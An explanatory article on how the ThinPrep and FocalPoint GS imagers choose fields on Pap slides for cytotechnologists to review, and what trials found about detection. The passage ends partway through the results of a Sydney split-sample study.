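# Machine-selected fields of view in cervical cytology screening: what the human reader sees and can catch

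## How a Pap slide is read and what an imager changes

Location-guided screening is a method of reading Pap tests, the microscope slides of cervical cells that laboratories examine for early signs of cancer. A machine, the imager, scans the whole slide, ranks the objects on it and stores the positions of a few of them. A trained reader looks at those places first. If everything in them looks normal, the reader can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If something looks suspicious, the reader goes over the whole slide. Two such systems reached the American market in the 2000s. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System shows the reader 22 places on each slide, and the FocalPoint GS, from Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), shows 10.

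Most slides hold nothing abnormal, which is why the method saves time. But a slide can be reported negative when no person has looked at most of it. Any abnormal cells on that slide are found only if the imager includes them in one of the selected fields and the reader recognises them there.

### The test and the manual read

Most cancers of the cervix, the lower end of the womb, begin where the flat, or squamous, cells of its outer surface meet the glandular cells of the canal inside. They usually take years to develop, passing through precancerous stages that a doctor can treat. The Pap test, named after George Papanicolaou, came into use in the 1940s. A clinician brushes cells from the area where the two cell types meet, and a laboratory looks for abnormal ones.

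For decades, clinicians smeared the cells straight on to a glass slide, where blood, mucus and clumps of overlapping cells often hid the cells that mattered. In liquid-based preparation, which spread in the 1990s, the clinician instead puts the sample into a vial of preservative, and a laboratory processor lays some of the cells on the glass in a thin, even layer. The two main commercial versions are Hologic's ThinPrep and BD's SurePath. On a ThinPrep slide, the layer is a disc 20 mm across, called the "cell spot". A stain then darkens the nuclei so that their size and shape stand out.

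A cytotechnologist (in Britain, a cytoscreener), a laboratory professional trained to read cells, examines the slide first. In a full manual review, the cytotechnologist works at low magnification and moves across the slide in overlapping rows so that no cells are missed. The circle of slide visible at one position of the microscope is called a field of view. When a cell looks odd, with a nucleus too large, too dark or too irregular, the cytotechnologist switches to higher magnification and, if still in doubt, puts a dot of ink beside it. The work demands steady attention because a slide can carry tens of thousands of cells and very few abnormal ones. For one small study, Cytyc, which developed the ThinPrep imager and later became part of Hologic, included slides from cancer cases with only 5 to 20 cancer cells on them.

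Cytotechnologists refer slides with notable findings to a cytopathologist, a physician who specialises in diagnosis from cells. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) describes a large commercial laboratory in Dallas where the cytotechnologist signs out plain negative slides alone. Slides with reactive changes (harmless alterations from inflammation, for example) or anything worse go to the pathologist for the final diagnosis. The cytotechnologist is therefore usually the only person who looks at a plain negative slide, unless a quality check selects it for a second reading.

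### The grades and the measures

American laboratories, and many elsewhere, report their findings using the Bethesda System's categories. Murphy and colleagues took 1,500 consecutive slides from a week's routine work, and their final diagnoses give an idea of how rare each grade is.

| Result | What it means | Slides of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | No precancer or cancer seen | 1,402 (93.5%) |
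| ASC-US | Squamous cells that look atypical, significance uncertain | 56 (3.7%) |
| LSIL | Low-grade squamous abnormality, often a passing viral infection | 23 (1.5%) |
| ASC-H | Atypical squamous cells, high-grade abnormality not excluded | 2 (0.1%) |
| HSIL | High-grade squamous abnormality, the likeliest of these squamous grades to reflect precancer | 4 (0.3%) |
| Atypical glandular cells | Abnormality in glandular rather than squamous cells | 2 (0.1%) |
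| Unsatisfactory | Too few cells, or cells too obscured, to judge | 11 (0.7%) |

A plus sign after a grade means "or worse", so ASC-US+ covers every abnormal result from ASC-US to cancer. These grades describe loose cells. To assess the tissue, a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and takes a biopsy, and a pathologist grades any precancer as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) from 1 to 3. CIN2+ means CIN of grade 2 or worse, including cancer. Doctors usually treat CIN2+, and it is a more reliable standard for evaluating a screening method than a second opinion on the same slide.

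Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, a 2022 review, puts the sensitivity of cytology for high-grade precancer at only 50–70%, though its specificity is high. Screening programmes make up for missed cases by repeating the test every few years.

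Lasting infection with certain types of human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers, and an HPV test detects the virus's genetic material in a sample from the cervix. The test misses less precancer than cytology does, but it also flags many women whose infection will clear without treatment, so laboratories often read a Pap slide after a positive result.

### One slide through the ThinPrep imager

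The ThinPrep Imaging System consists of an image processor, a server and one or more motorised microscopes called Review Scopes. Laboratory staff load cassettes of stained slides into the processor. For each slide, the processor reads the identification number, scans the entire cell spot and picks out objects of interest based on cell features and how dark the nuclei are. It then stores the coordinates of 22 fields, which a Review Scope later locates using reference marks printed on the glass.

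Cytyc reported that in the trial supporting the system's approval, the imager could not read 732 of 10,359 slides (7.1%), most often because of air bubbles. Those slides needed a full manual review.

The glass slide then goes to the cytotechnologist, who places it on the Review Scope. Hologic's *ThinPrep® Imaging System Review Scope Operator's Manual* (2020) describes the next steps. The microscope reads the slide's number and fetches its 22 positions from the server. The cytotechnologist lines up three reference marks and presses a button on a small keypad, and the stage moves the first field into view. Each further press brings the next field. Hologic calls this phase Autolocate. The fields appear in order of their location on the slide, so a field's place in the sequence doesn't indicate how suspicious the imager found it.

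The object that led the imager to select a field normally lies near the centre. The cytotechnologist must still examine the entire field, an instruction the manual repeats several times, and can use the same keypad to change magnification or move off the field to see what lies next to it. The cytotechnologist also uses the 22 fields to look for signs of infection and check that the sample contains enough cells. The minimum is 5,000 cells, or about 60 per field at low magnification. Where cells are scarce, an accepted alternative is to count them in ten fields across the diameter of the spot.

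If a field contains anything suspect, the cytotechnologist presses a button to mark it electronically. If even one field is marked, the manual requires a review of the whole cell spot. The microscope's Autoscan function helps by moving the slide along a fixed path until the entire spot has passed through view. The cytotechnologist can choose continuous or stop-and-start movement, set the speed and decide how far neighbouring rows overlap. A pen on the microscope then dots the marked places for the cytopathologist.

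If the cytotechnologist has marked no fields after viewing all 22, the console offers a choice between scanning the slide anyway and finishing. Finishing completes the review, and the cytotechnologist can report a negative result. The pen records a completed review with a small double line on the cover slip. The line is the same, and in the same place, whether the cytotechnologist saw only the 22 fields or went on to view the whole spot with Autoscan. Except on slides the system cannot image, the cytotechnologist decides whether to look further. An abnormal cell in one of the 22 fields leads to a full review only if the cytotechnologist notices it and presses the button.

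American workload rules allow for the shorter time it takes to read only the 22 fields. A cytotechnologist may examine at most 100 slides in a working day of eight hours or more. A slide counts as half a slide towards that limit if only its selected fields are read, as one if it gets a full manual review, and as one and a half if it gets both.

A full review of a ThinPrep slide takes about 120 fields, so the 22 fields are 18% of that number. Their share of the area is somewhat larger, because fields overlap in a full review. With a standard eyepiece, the low-power field is 2.2 mm across, and Hologic's manual calculates that the cell spot has the area of 82.6 such circles. A full review takes more fields than that because circles cannot cover a disc without overlapping. Twenty-two fields that do not overlap one another therefore cover at most 27% of the spot. On either count, at least 73%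 of the spot lies outside the fields the cytotechnologist has to look at before reporting the slide negative.

Hologic has since put the same procedure into a single desktop machine, the ThinPrep Integrated Imager. According to the *ThinPrep™ Integrated Imager Instructions for Use* (2021), it scans a slide in about 90 seconds and then serves as the microscope on which the cytotechnologist steps through the 22 fields, either immediately or later in a batch. Hologic's *FDA Approval of ThinPrep® Integrated Imager Expands Automated Imaging for Pap Testing* presents it as a product for small and mid-sized laboratories, which might not need a separate processor and several microscopes.

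### FocalPoint GS

BD's system, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008, works on SurePath slides and follows the same general plan. The Slide Profiler scans the slides, and the GS Review Station, a motorised microscope, takes the cytotechnologist to 10 selected fields instead of 22. If these fields look normal, the slide can be reported as negative; otherwise, it gets a full manual review.

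FocalPoint also ranks whole slides by how likely they are to be abnormal. A laboratory can use the ranking to choose which negative slides to review again, and BD offers the option of leaving the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of the total, without human review. The ThinPrep imager has no equivalent, and a person views at least 22 fields on every slide it processes.

The ratio of 22 to 120 does not apply to FocalPoint. SurePath spreads its cells over a smaller circle than ThinPrep does, so 10 fields make up a larger part of a SurePath slide than of a ThinPrep slide.

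### Where the two systems stand in 2026

Both systems are old by the standards of medical software, and both remain in use. In September 2025, Murphy and colleagues called the ThinPrep Imaging System the current standard of care and image-guided reading the gold standard for cervical cytology in the United States. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Hologic, but the other six work for a laboratory that used the system routinely. Hologic does not appear to have announced an end to sales or support of either ThinPrep imager.

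BD (2026) announced that it had completed the transfer of its diagnostics business, including FocalPoint GS, to Waters Corporation, a maker of laboratory instruments, on 9 February 2026. BD (2026) has promised customers that the product range, prices, installation and servicing will not change. BD remains the legal manufacturer until regulators have processed the handover, and its product page still listed FocalPoint GS in April 2026.

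Its position in Europe is harder to establish. BD also still presented the system that April on *Cervical Cytology Instruments*, a page for customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. However, according to the revision history in a BD user manual for FocalPoint, the company removed the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European Union requirements, and the address of its European representative in March 2022. BD may have withdrawn the system from the European market, or it may only have created a separate manual for European customers.

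The larger change is that fewer slides need reading. The Netherlands and Australia moved to HPV-first screening in 2017, and England had done so by the end of 2019. In this approach, the laboratory tests the sample for the virus and reads a slide mainly when the result is positive. Imagers were designed for a high volume of slides that are nearly all normal, and HPV-first screening removes much of that work. The remaining slides come from women at higher risk, so a larger share contain something that triggers a full manual review, and the imager saves less time per slide. In the United States, by contrast, guidelines have kept the Pap test as an option, alone or alongside an HPV test, and Germany offers women from the age of 35 both tests together every three years. Laboratories in those countries still have large numbers of mostly negative slides to read.

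Newer digital cytology systems photograph the whole slide, and an artificial-intelligence algorithm chooses cell images to show the reader in a gallery. As with the imager, the reader begins with what a machine has selected, but sees it on a screen instead of at a series of stops under a microscope. Hologic's version, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, received its European CE mark in 2020 and FDA clearance in 2024. When Murphy and colleagues had the same 1,500 slides read both ways, the average review took 70 seconds with the gallery and 138 seconds with the ThinPrep imager, Hologic's older product. The time spent handling glass slides each day fell from over five hours to just over one. Hologic's *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System* page advertises a review time about 50% shorter than the imager's.

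The same kind of system has begun to replace FocalPoint, at least in Germany. Techcyte's *Karlsruhe laboratory completes transition from BD FocalPoint to a digital, AI-assisted workflow* (2026) reports that Cytolab, which had combined manual screening with FocalPoint, has used Techcyte's SureView for routine screening since January 2026. SureView's exclusive distributor is Waters, which also took over BD's diagnostics business. A second German laboratory, OptiPath, had adopted SureView by July, according to Techcyte (2026). In the United States, SureView is for research use only, and Hologic's cleared system reads ThinPrep slides. An American laboratory that prepares its slides with SurePath and wants machine-guided routine screening therefore still has reason to keep FocalPoint GS.

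## How the machine chooses the fields

The ThinPrep imager stores 22 fields for every slide it can read, whether the slide contains cancer or nothing abnormal. Its software ranks the objects on a slide by comparing them with one another. FocalPoint GS picks its 10 fields in much the same way but also scores the slide as a whole.

### Earlier machines

Both systems had forerunners in the 1990s that worked on conventional smears. PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems, scanned smears that a laboratory had already called negative and displayed 128 images of suspicious cells from each. If any looked abnormal to the cytotechnologist, the slide went back under the microscope. An early patent for a machine of this kind, *Neural network based automated cytological specimen classification system and method*, describes a two-pass search. The first pass picks out objects by how much light they absorb,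 and the second uses a trained neural network to separate malignant and premalignant cells from the other objects.

A lawsuit between the makers of the two modern systems involved a related patent. The US District Court, D. Massachusetts, described the patent in *Cytyc Corporation v. TriPath Imaging, Inc* (2007). The computer first discards objects too small, too dark or too light to be malignant. It then gives each remaining suspicious cell a value from 0.1 (probably benign) to 0.9 (probably malignant) and shows the 64 most suspect cells to a cytotechnologist. TriPath, which made FocalPoint before BD did, argued that Cytyc's imager infringed this patent and three others. The judge found that earlier work had already disclosed a method of ranking the objects in a specimen.

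NeoPath's AutoPap scored whole smears. From 1998, American laboratories could use it for first-line screening and report the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative without a human reading. The PapMap, added later, was a printed map of the slide that marked the most suspicious fields so that a cytotechnologist could find them with an ordinary microscope. AutoPap was later renamed FocalPoint, and the GS Review Station replaced the paper map with a motorised stage.

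### Measuring darkness

Abnormal squamous cells tend to have large, dark nuclei, partly because they often contain more DNA than normal cells and so take up more stain. To measure this, the ThinPrep imager's camera records how much light passes through the slide at each pixel. A pixel's optical density is the base-10 logarithm of the light that enters the slide there divided by the light that comes out. The density is 0.3 if half the light gets through and 1 if a tenth does. The integrated optical density of a nucleus is the sum of the densities of all its pixels, so it rises with both size and darkness.

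Some invented figures show how size and darkness trade off. A normal nucleus that covers 70 pixels at an average density of 0.4 has an integrated density of 28. A large abnormal nucleus of 300 pixels at 0.5 reaches 150. A small but very dark nucleus, the kind that some high-grade lesions shed, might cover 150 pixels at 0.7 and reach 105. It would rank below a harmless, enlarged nucleus of 300 pixels at 0.4, which reaches 120. Ranking by average density would reverse the order of the last two, but it would not account for size.

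Cytyc's patent *System for Organizing Multiple Objects of Interest in Field of Interest* (2005) allows either measure. The District Court and the University of Rochester study *Effect of Thin Prep® imaging system on laboratory rate and relative sensitivity* (2013) both describe the product as using the integrated measure. The Rochester study adds that the chosen fields include cells whose nuclei are large relative to the rest of the cell. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* is vaguer, mentioning only "cellular features and nuclear darkness".

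Because the measurement depends on dye, the laboratory has to use Hologic's own ThinPrep Stain and follow its protocol. A nucleus in a weakly stained batch would have a lower measured density even if the cell were unchanged. If every nucleus on a slide were paler by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same, but any step that used a fixed cut-off for darkness would start to miss nuclei. Isenstein, Wong and Zahniser (2012), in *Method and system of determining the stain quality of slides*, a Cytyc patent, proposed software that plots the area of each nucleus against its integrated optical density and uses the distribution of the points to determine whether the stain is good enough.

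### From 2,000 images to 22 fields

The 2005 patent gives the fullest description of how the machine selects fields. It describes one version, and Cytyc or Hologic may have changed the details since, but the number of fields and the use of nuclear darkness match the product's labelling.

The camera takes about 2,000 images of each slide, each 640 by 480 pixels. If the images cover the 20 mm cell spot without overlapping, each pixel is about 0.7 micrometres wide. The imager processes 250 slides in about 16 hours, or just under four minutes per slide. The software analyses each image in turn.

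1. It masks every pixel too light to belong to a nucleus. What remains is a set of dark blobs.
2. It shaves the edges of the blobs, which removes specks a few pixels across and the thin strands that join neighbouring blobs.
3. It sorts the blobs by size. In the patent's example, a blob of more than 500 pixels counts as a cluster and anything smaller as a single object. Single objects have to pass tests of area, outline, average darkness and how much their darkness varies from point to point.
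4. It cleans up the survivors and sharpens the borders of the clusters. From each cluster it also extracts the individual object or objects with the highest integrated optical density.
5. It measures a range of features on each object, combines them into a score and discards objects whose score suggests debris or some other artefact.
6. It ranks the remaining objects by optical density and stores up to 10 single objects and 3 clusters from each image, with their coordinates.

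The machine therefore uses the feature score in step 5 to remove rubbish, then ranks what is left by density. PAPNET-style machines instead used density as a coarse filter before a trained classifier.

At 10 per image, 2,000 images could yield as many as 20,000 single objects. The software cuts these to the top 100 for the whole slide and makes a second list of the top 20 clusters. It then fits the objects into fields. It places the highest-ranked single object in the first field, then draws a box around that object and the second-ranked one. If the box is no larger than a field, the second object joins the first; if not, the software leaves it for a later field. It tests the third object in the same way against everything already in the field, and continues through all 100. It then tests the clusters, so any that lie close by can share the field. The next field starts from the objects not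 yet placed.

Twenty of the 22 fields start from single objects and two from clusters, so both kinds are always included. Grouping the listed objects keeps the cytotechnologist from seeing the same cells twice in overlapping fields and lets the 22 fields show far more than 22 objects.

Each new field starts with the highest-ranked object not yet shown, so an abnormal cell is certain to appear if it ranks among the top 20 single objects. An object ranked between 21 and 100 appears if it lies near enough to a higher-ranked one or if enough of the objects above it share fields. Below 100, a cell appears only if it lies in a field chosen for something else. Ranking in the top 20 is a demanding standard for a single cell on a slide with tens of thousands, but if the slide has many abnormal cells, only one of them has to meet it.

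Once the fields are chosen, the software works out a short path between them. *Systems and methods for enhanced cytological specimen review* (D'Errico, Linder and colleagues, 2007) describes this as a modified "traveling salesman" algorithm, named after the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The cytotechnologist therefore sees the fields in order of position rather than how suspicious they are.

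### What the ranking can leave out

The first step masks nuclei that are too pale, so they are never ranked. A small nucleus contributes fewer pixels to the sum, so it has to be darker than a large one to reach the same total. A scarcity of cells doesn't lower the rank of any one cell, but it leaves fewer that might reach the list.

Harmless cells can also keep an abnormal cell from being selected. When the surface of the cervix heals after inflammation or injury, it sheds repair cells with enlarged nuclei. Another Cytyc patent, *Method and system for processing an image of a biological specimen*, warns that these "false alarms" may rank above malignant or premalignant cells. The imager may then choose fields around the repair cells instead of fields with the abnormal ones. Under the 2005 procedure, an abnormal single cell is selected as long as fewer than 20 single objects rank above it,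 and a slide from an inflamed cervix could well contain more than 20 repair cells. However, patents describe faults to promote a remedy, and this one gives no indication of how often the problem occurs.

In a patent application, D'Errico and colleagues suggested varying the number of fields from slide to slide. The imager would measure features associated with a higher risk of abnormality, such as blood, an opaque specimen or an unusual number of nuclei with high optical density. If any of them fell in the risky range, it would select more objects or fields than usual. They also proposed showing the most suspicious objects a second time if the cytotechnologist had marked nothing on the first pass. Cytyc abandoned the application, and Hologic's 2020 manual still specifies 22 fields for every slide.

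Slides that the imager can't read at all are a safer kind of failure, because a person reads them in full. Air bubbles caused most of these failures in the approval trial. Cytyc also listed poor focus, slide density and identification numbers the machine failed to read. Handling caused other failures, when slides were out of position, two slides were in one cassette slot, or a slide had already been imaged and the machine would not accept it again. Hologic's later labelling repeats the trial's 7.1% failure rate without updating it, so the figure is a poor guide to how many slides a modern laboratory has to read by hand. Hologic also recommends manual review for slides made from reprocessed vials, on which it has not evaluated the imager.

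The laboratory loses time when the machine cannot read a slide. If the machine reads a slide but ranks its abnormal cells too low to be shown, the cytotechnologist gets no warning, because the machine presents 22 fields whether or not they include those cells.

### What random fields would show

A selection of fields can look impressive simply because an abnormal slide has abnormal cells all over it. A useful baseline is an imager that ignores the cells and draws its 22 fields at random. Suppose a full review takes 120 fields and N abnormal cells lie at random on the slide. Each cell has a 98 in 120 chance of lying outside the chosen fields. If the positions of the cells are independent of one another, the chance that all N lie outside is (98/120) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that the fields show at least one is

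1 − (98/120)^N.

The share is 22 in 120 if each field counts as an equal part of the slide. Measured by area, it can be as high as 27%, which makes a random selection even more successful.

| Abnormal cells on the slide | Chance of showing at least one, 22 of 120 fields | Same, if the fields cover 27% of the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 27% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% |
| 5 | 64% | 79% |
| 10 | 87% | 95% |
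| 20 | 98% | 99.8% |

*ThinPrep imaging follows ThinPrep Pap to market*, an article in the laboratory trade magazine CLP, puts a full review at "130 or so" fields instead of 120. Using 130 lowers the figure for five cells from 64% to 60% and changes little else.

Whether the abnormal cells are positioned independently of one another matters more. Shaking the vial scatters the cells, but cells that cling together stay together on the slide. Five abnormal cells in one clump behave like a single cell, so the chance of showing them falls from 64% to 18%. N is therefore best read as the number of separate places where abnormal cells lie.

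Against this baseline, slides with 20 or more scattered abnormal cells are a weak test of the selection. A useful test needs slides with very few. Cytyc's small study of cancer slides, part of the file for the FDA, seems at first to provide one. A cytopathologist counted the cancer cells on each of 33 slides from cancer and precancer cases. Some slides had only 5 to 20, and others had more than 20. After the imager had processed the slides, cytotechnologists examined only the 22 fields it selected and recorded every abnormal cell type they found. The same cytopathologist later checked those fields without access to the original counts.

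The cytotechnologists recognised abnormal cells in the fields from all 33 slides. The grades ranged from atypical cells to cancer, and any of these grades would have led to a full manual review in routine use. The cytopathologist classified every slide as cancer, HSIL or atypical glandular cells, all of which are more serious than ASC-US.

This result is stronger evidence for the ranking if more of the slides had few cancer cells. If all 33 had exactly five, random fields would include one on about 21 slides on average, and the chance of including one on every slide would be less than one in a million. If all 33 had 20, random fields would include one on every slide 56% of the time. Cytyc's summary doesn't break down the 33 slides into the two groups. Seven slides with five cells each would be enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, since random fields would show a cancer cell on all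 seven only 4% of the time. With 10 cells each, it would take 22 slides to make luck as unlikely.

Even these calculations overstate the imager's advantage over random selection. The first count covered only cancer cells, and the cytopathologist did not have to record abnormal cells of other grades. Yet the study counted a slide as a success if the fields held any abnormal cell, including an atypical one. Slides from women with cancer often also carry precancerous and atypical cells, so there were probably more cells that could lead to a full review than the 5 to 20 in Cytyc's description, and randomly chosen fields would have succeeded more often than calculated.

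The sample is also small. If the imager showed no abnormal cells on 9% of such slides, it would still succeed on 33 in a row about one time in 20. The study therefore rules out only miss rates much above 9%, at the usual 95% level. Cytyc concluded that the imager "will accurately lead to a full manual slide review" for cancer and its precursors. The result supports that for most cancer slides, but it is also consistent with several misses per hundred. It is even weaker evidence about slides with one or two small precancerous cells, which the study didn't include and for which the ranking matters most.

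### FocalPoint's slide score

FocalPoint starts with a similar search, then uses the results to rank the fields. NeoPath's patent *Field prioritization apparatus and method* describes a low-magnification (4×) scan for potentially abnormal cells and dense clusters. The software measures features such as size, shape and optical density, compares them with criteria set during training and gives each field a likelihood value. It can then order the fields by these values and select the top 10.

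The machine combines evidence from the whole slide into the slide score. *Apparatus for identification and integration of multiple cell patterns*, also a NeoPath patent, describes software that classifies single cells, groups of cells and thick groups separately, then integrates the results. A threshold separates slides treated as normal, which FocalPoint labels No Further Review, from those that need human review. FocalPoint ranks the slides that need review by score and splits them into quintiles, or fifths, from the most to the least likely to be abnormal. Quintiles are relative, so a slide in the top fifth at a laboratory with mostly healthy patients might rank lower at a clinic for women with earlier abnormal results.

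A fixed threshold would have a problem similar to the one ThinPrep has with stain. Slides from a laboratory that stains more heavily might all score higher, and too few would qualify as normal. *Method for cytological system dynamic normalization* (Frost, Lee and colleagues, 1997) describes a three-step process for adjusting NeoPath's threshold as the machine runs.

While TriPath was selling the system, a Kaiser laboratory archived about 20% of cases as negative without a cytotechnologist's review, CAP Today reported in *How Pap test automation is playing out*. One of the laboratory's doctors called this "a godsend" during a shortage of cytotechnologists.

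The best measure of the risk comes from MAVARIC, an English trial that compared machine-assisted with manual reading and published its results in 2011. FocalPoint placed 21.9% of its slides in the No Further Review group. Of 321 women with CIN2+ whose slides it had scored, 10 (3.1%) were in that group. If the score were unrelated to disease, about 70 would have been. A slide in No Further Review was roughly one-ninth as likely to come from a woman with CIN2+ as a slide that FocalPoint sent for reading. This is much better evidence that the ranking works than Cytyc's 33 slides, because tissue confirmed the disease and the result can be compared with chance.

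With only ten cases, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 6%. A human reader might not have caught all ten, because cytology misses a good deal of precancer even on slides that people read, and a slide with a very low score probably has few abnormal cells or ones that are hard to notice. But women with negative results don't usually have a biopsy, so some disease in the low-scoring group may never have been found.

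The two uses of FocalPoint's ranking also carry different risks. A cytotechnologist reviewing the 10 fields can notice an abnormal cell next to the one the software flagged, or see that the sample is poor. If a slide is classified as No Further Review, nobody can catch a mistake in its score unless the laboratory selects it for a quality check.

### Deep-learning selectors

The ThinPrep and FocalPoint software measures features that engineers chose in advance, such as area and density. A deep-learning system learns its own features from large numbers of images in which specialists have marked abnormal cells. *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, built in Wuhan and tested directly against the ThinPrep imager's choice of fields.

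Cheng and colleagues' system uses three neural networks. The first scans the slide at low resolution and flags suspicious areas. The second examines those areas at twice the resolution and estimates the probability that each contains an abnormal cell. The software displays the 10 areas with the highest probabilities, and the third network uses their features to estimate whether the slide as a whole is abnormal. The group deliberately used varied slides, 3,545 in all, from five hospitals and five kinds of scanner, with 79,911 marked cells. They argue that Hologic and BD avoided differences between laboratories by controlling the preparation, stain and scanner, whereas their own system should cope with slides from many sources.

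Three cytopathologists judged the top 10 images from each of 447 abnormal slides in two sets kept out of the training. On average they considered 88.5% of the images truly abnormal, with individual figures ranging from 80.6% to 96.8%. When the three voted, every slide had at least one abnormal cell among its recommended images. By the same reasoning that gives 9% for the 33 ThinPrep slides, this result rules out a miss rate much above 0.7% on slides like these. But cytologists had called these slides abnormal, so the set excludes any precancer they had overlooked.

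For the comparison with ThinPrep, the researchers took samples from 58 women with abnormal results at a hospital that used Hologic's imager. The imager chose 22 fields on each slide. The researchers then scanned the same slides on another machine, and their own deep-learning system chose 20 small regions. Three cytopathologists assessed both sets and found abnormal cells in a larger share of the deep-learning system's regions than of the imager's fields.

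That is evidence of a better ranking, but it doesn't show that the imager would have missed any patients. One recognisable abnormal cell is enough to trigger a full review, so it would be more important to count the slides on which each system showed nothing abnormal. Also, if the hospital had found the 58 cases with the help of its imager, the comparison could not have included slides on which the imager had failed.

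The two systems also show the reader very different amounts of the slide. Each of the deep-learning regions measured about 60 by 60 micrometres, while a ThinPrep field is 2.2 mm across and has about a thousand times that area. The reader has to find the abnormal cell within a ThinPrep field, whereas a 60-micrometre region holds little besides the cell itself. But large fields give the reader a chance to see cells that the ranking missed. Twenty-two ThinPrep fields cover up to 27% of the cell spot, while 20 small regions cover about 0.02%. If a slide had 20 scattered abnormal cells, random ThinPrep fields would show at least one 98% of the time, and random small regions would do so about 0.5% of the time. A reader using a gallery of small images therefore depends almost entirely on the algorithm, unless they open the wider image around them.

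Cheng and colleagues also considered a use similar to No Further Review. Of their 1,170 test slides, 49.3% of the negative ones and none of the abnormal ones scored below a certain cut-off. This figure is not equivalent to FocalPoint's 21.9%, because the researchers set their cut-off after the results were in, at the score of the lowest-ranked abnormal slide, whereas a laboratory has to fix its threshold beforehand. They note that the cut-off would differ in another set of slides. Unlike MAVARIC, they also did not check the slides against tissue.

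The system performed worse on 395 slides from women with HPV infections, the women whose slides an HPV-first programme sends for reading. It correctly classified 79.3% of the abnormal slides and 81.9% of the negative ones, down from 95.1% and 93.5% in the main test. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to bacterial infections on many of the negative slides and expected training on HPV-positive samples to help.

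## What the trials found about detection

The trials of guided reading tested the imager and the reader together, usually against a reader who examined the whole slide. The large trials published between 2002 and 2011 gave conflicting results. In the trials that supported the two American approvals, guided reading did about as well as manual reading or better. An Australian study found that guided reading detected more precancer than reading conventional smears. MAVARIC, the English trial that also tested FocalPoint's slide score, found that guided reading missed more precancer than manual reading.

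### The American approval trials

Cytyc's *Imaging System* (2002), the company's summary of its evidence for the FDA, describes an 11-month trial at four American laboratories, with two cytotechnologists at each. The laboratories first read every ThinPrep slide manually, in their usual way, then read it again with the imager after 48 days. If the imager couldn't process a slide, they read it manually again, as they would in routine work. The main analysis covered 9,550 women. Most had come for routine screening, and the rest had a recent abnormal result.

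Three independent cytopathologists then examined the 639 slides on which the two readings differed, the 355 that both readings had called abnormal, and a random 5% of the 8,550 that both had called negative. Two of the three had to agree on what a slide showed. If they didn't, all three looked at it together through a shared microscope.

| Panel's diagnosis | Slides | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, guided | Difference in points (95% interval) |
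|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US+ | 692 | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) |
| LSIL+ | 375 | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| HSIL+ | 139 | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Specificity hardly changed. For ASC-US+ it was 97.6% with manual reading and 97.8% with guided reading.

Only the gain for ASC-US+ is too large to put down to chance. Guided reading detected 44 more abnormal slides than manual reading, and 38 of them were ASC-US, the mildest grade. For HSIL+ the difference was eight slides. The trial counted an HSIL slide as detected only if the reader graded it HSIL or worse, so many of the "misses" were slides that the reader had called abnormal but graded too low. Those women would still have had some follow-up. Readers called six of the 138 HSIL slides negative in manual reading and two in guided reading. This difference favours the imager, but the numbers are very small.

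The 5% sample is a weak point. Among its 428 slides the panel found three with ASC-US and none with anything worse. Cytyc's statisticians scaled this up to the other slides that both readings had called negative, so about 56 of the 692 abnormal slides in the table were estimated rather than identified. The true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 175. Both readings could also have missed as many as 60 HSIL slides, even though the sample contained none. If they had missed 60, the sensitivity for HSIL+ would fall to 52% for manual reading and 56% for guided reading. The eight-slide difference would remain, because both methods would have missed the same additional slides.

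The change in sensitivity for ASC-US+ also varied between laboratories, from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 14.4. Each site had only two cytotechnologists, so their individual habits could account for much of that variation. Because the manual reading always came first, the trial can't separate the effect of the imager from any change in how the laboratories read slides during those 48 days.

Guided reading was worse than manual reading at recognising unsatisfactory slides. Of the 58 slides the panel judged unsatisfactory, manual reading had identified 17 and guided reading eight. This matters for detection because a slide with too few cells can look normal when the abnormal cells never reached the glass. Cytyc reviewed the slides on which the two readings disagreed about adequacy, found that the trial's method of estimating cell numbers was unreliable, and recommended that cytotechnologists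 count cells instead.

*The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System* (Wilbur et al., 2009) reported a much larger effect in a trial of 12,313 slides. Sensitivity for HSIL or worse (HSIL+) was 65.7% with manual reading and 85.3% with guided reading. Specificity fell by 2.6 points, or about 26 more false positives for every 1,000 slides without HSIL+.

Part of that gain reflects the weak manual reading it was measured against. Manual readers detected 74.1% of HSIL+ slides in the ThinPrep trial, about eight points more than in the FocalPoint trial. Detection rates with guided reading were closer together, at 79.9% and 85.3%. The trials used different slides, readers and panels, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

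### Split samples in Sydney

An expert panel can confirm that a slide contains abnormal cells, but not that the woman has precancer, and it can't detect precancer that left no recognisable cells on the slide. *Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager* (Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues, 2007) used tissue as its standard instead. The study took place at a large Sydney laboratory, where some women had chosen to have two tests made from one sample. The clinician smeared cells on a glass slide for a conventional Pap smear, then rinsed the remaining cells off the collecting instrument into a vial, and the laboratory used these to make a ThinPrep slide.

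Between August 2004 and June 2005 the laboratory read 55,164 such pairs. Cytologists read the smear manually and the ThinPrep slide with the imager, and nobody reading one slide knew the result of the other. Both slides then went through the same chain of checks by senior cytologists and pathologists.

Australian laboratories at that time reported the grade of CIN that the cells suggested, and guidelines recommended colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, for women with a report of CIN1 or worse. Davey and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs in which only one slide reached that threshold. Pairs in which both slides reached it would add the same number of cases to each side of the comparison, so leaving them out did not change the difference.

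| | Only the imager-read slide showed CIN1 or worse | Only the conventional smear did |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 550 | 294 |
| Women with a biopsy result | 380 | 210 |
| CIN2+ on biopsy | 133 | 62 |

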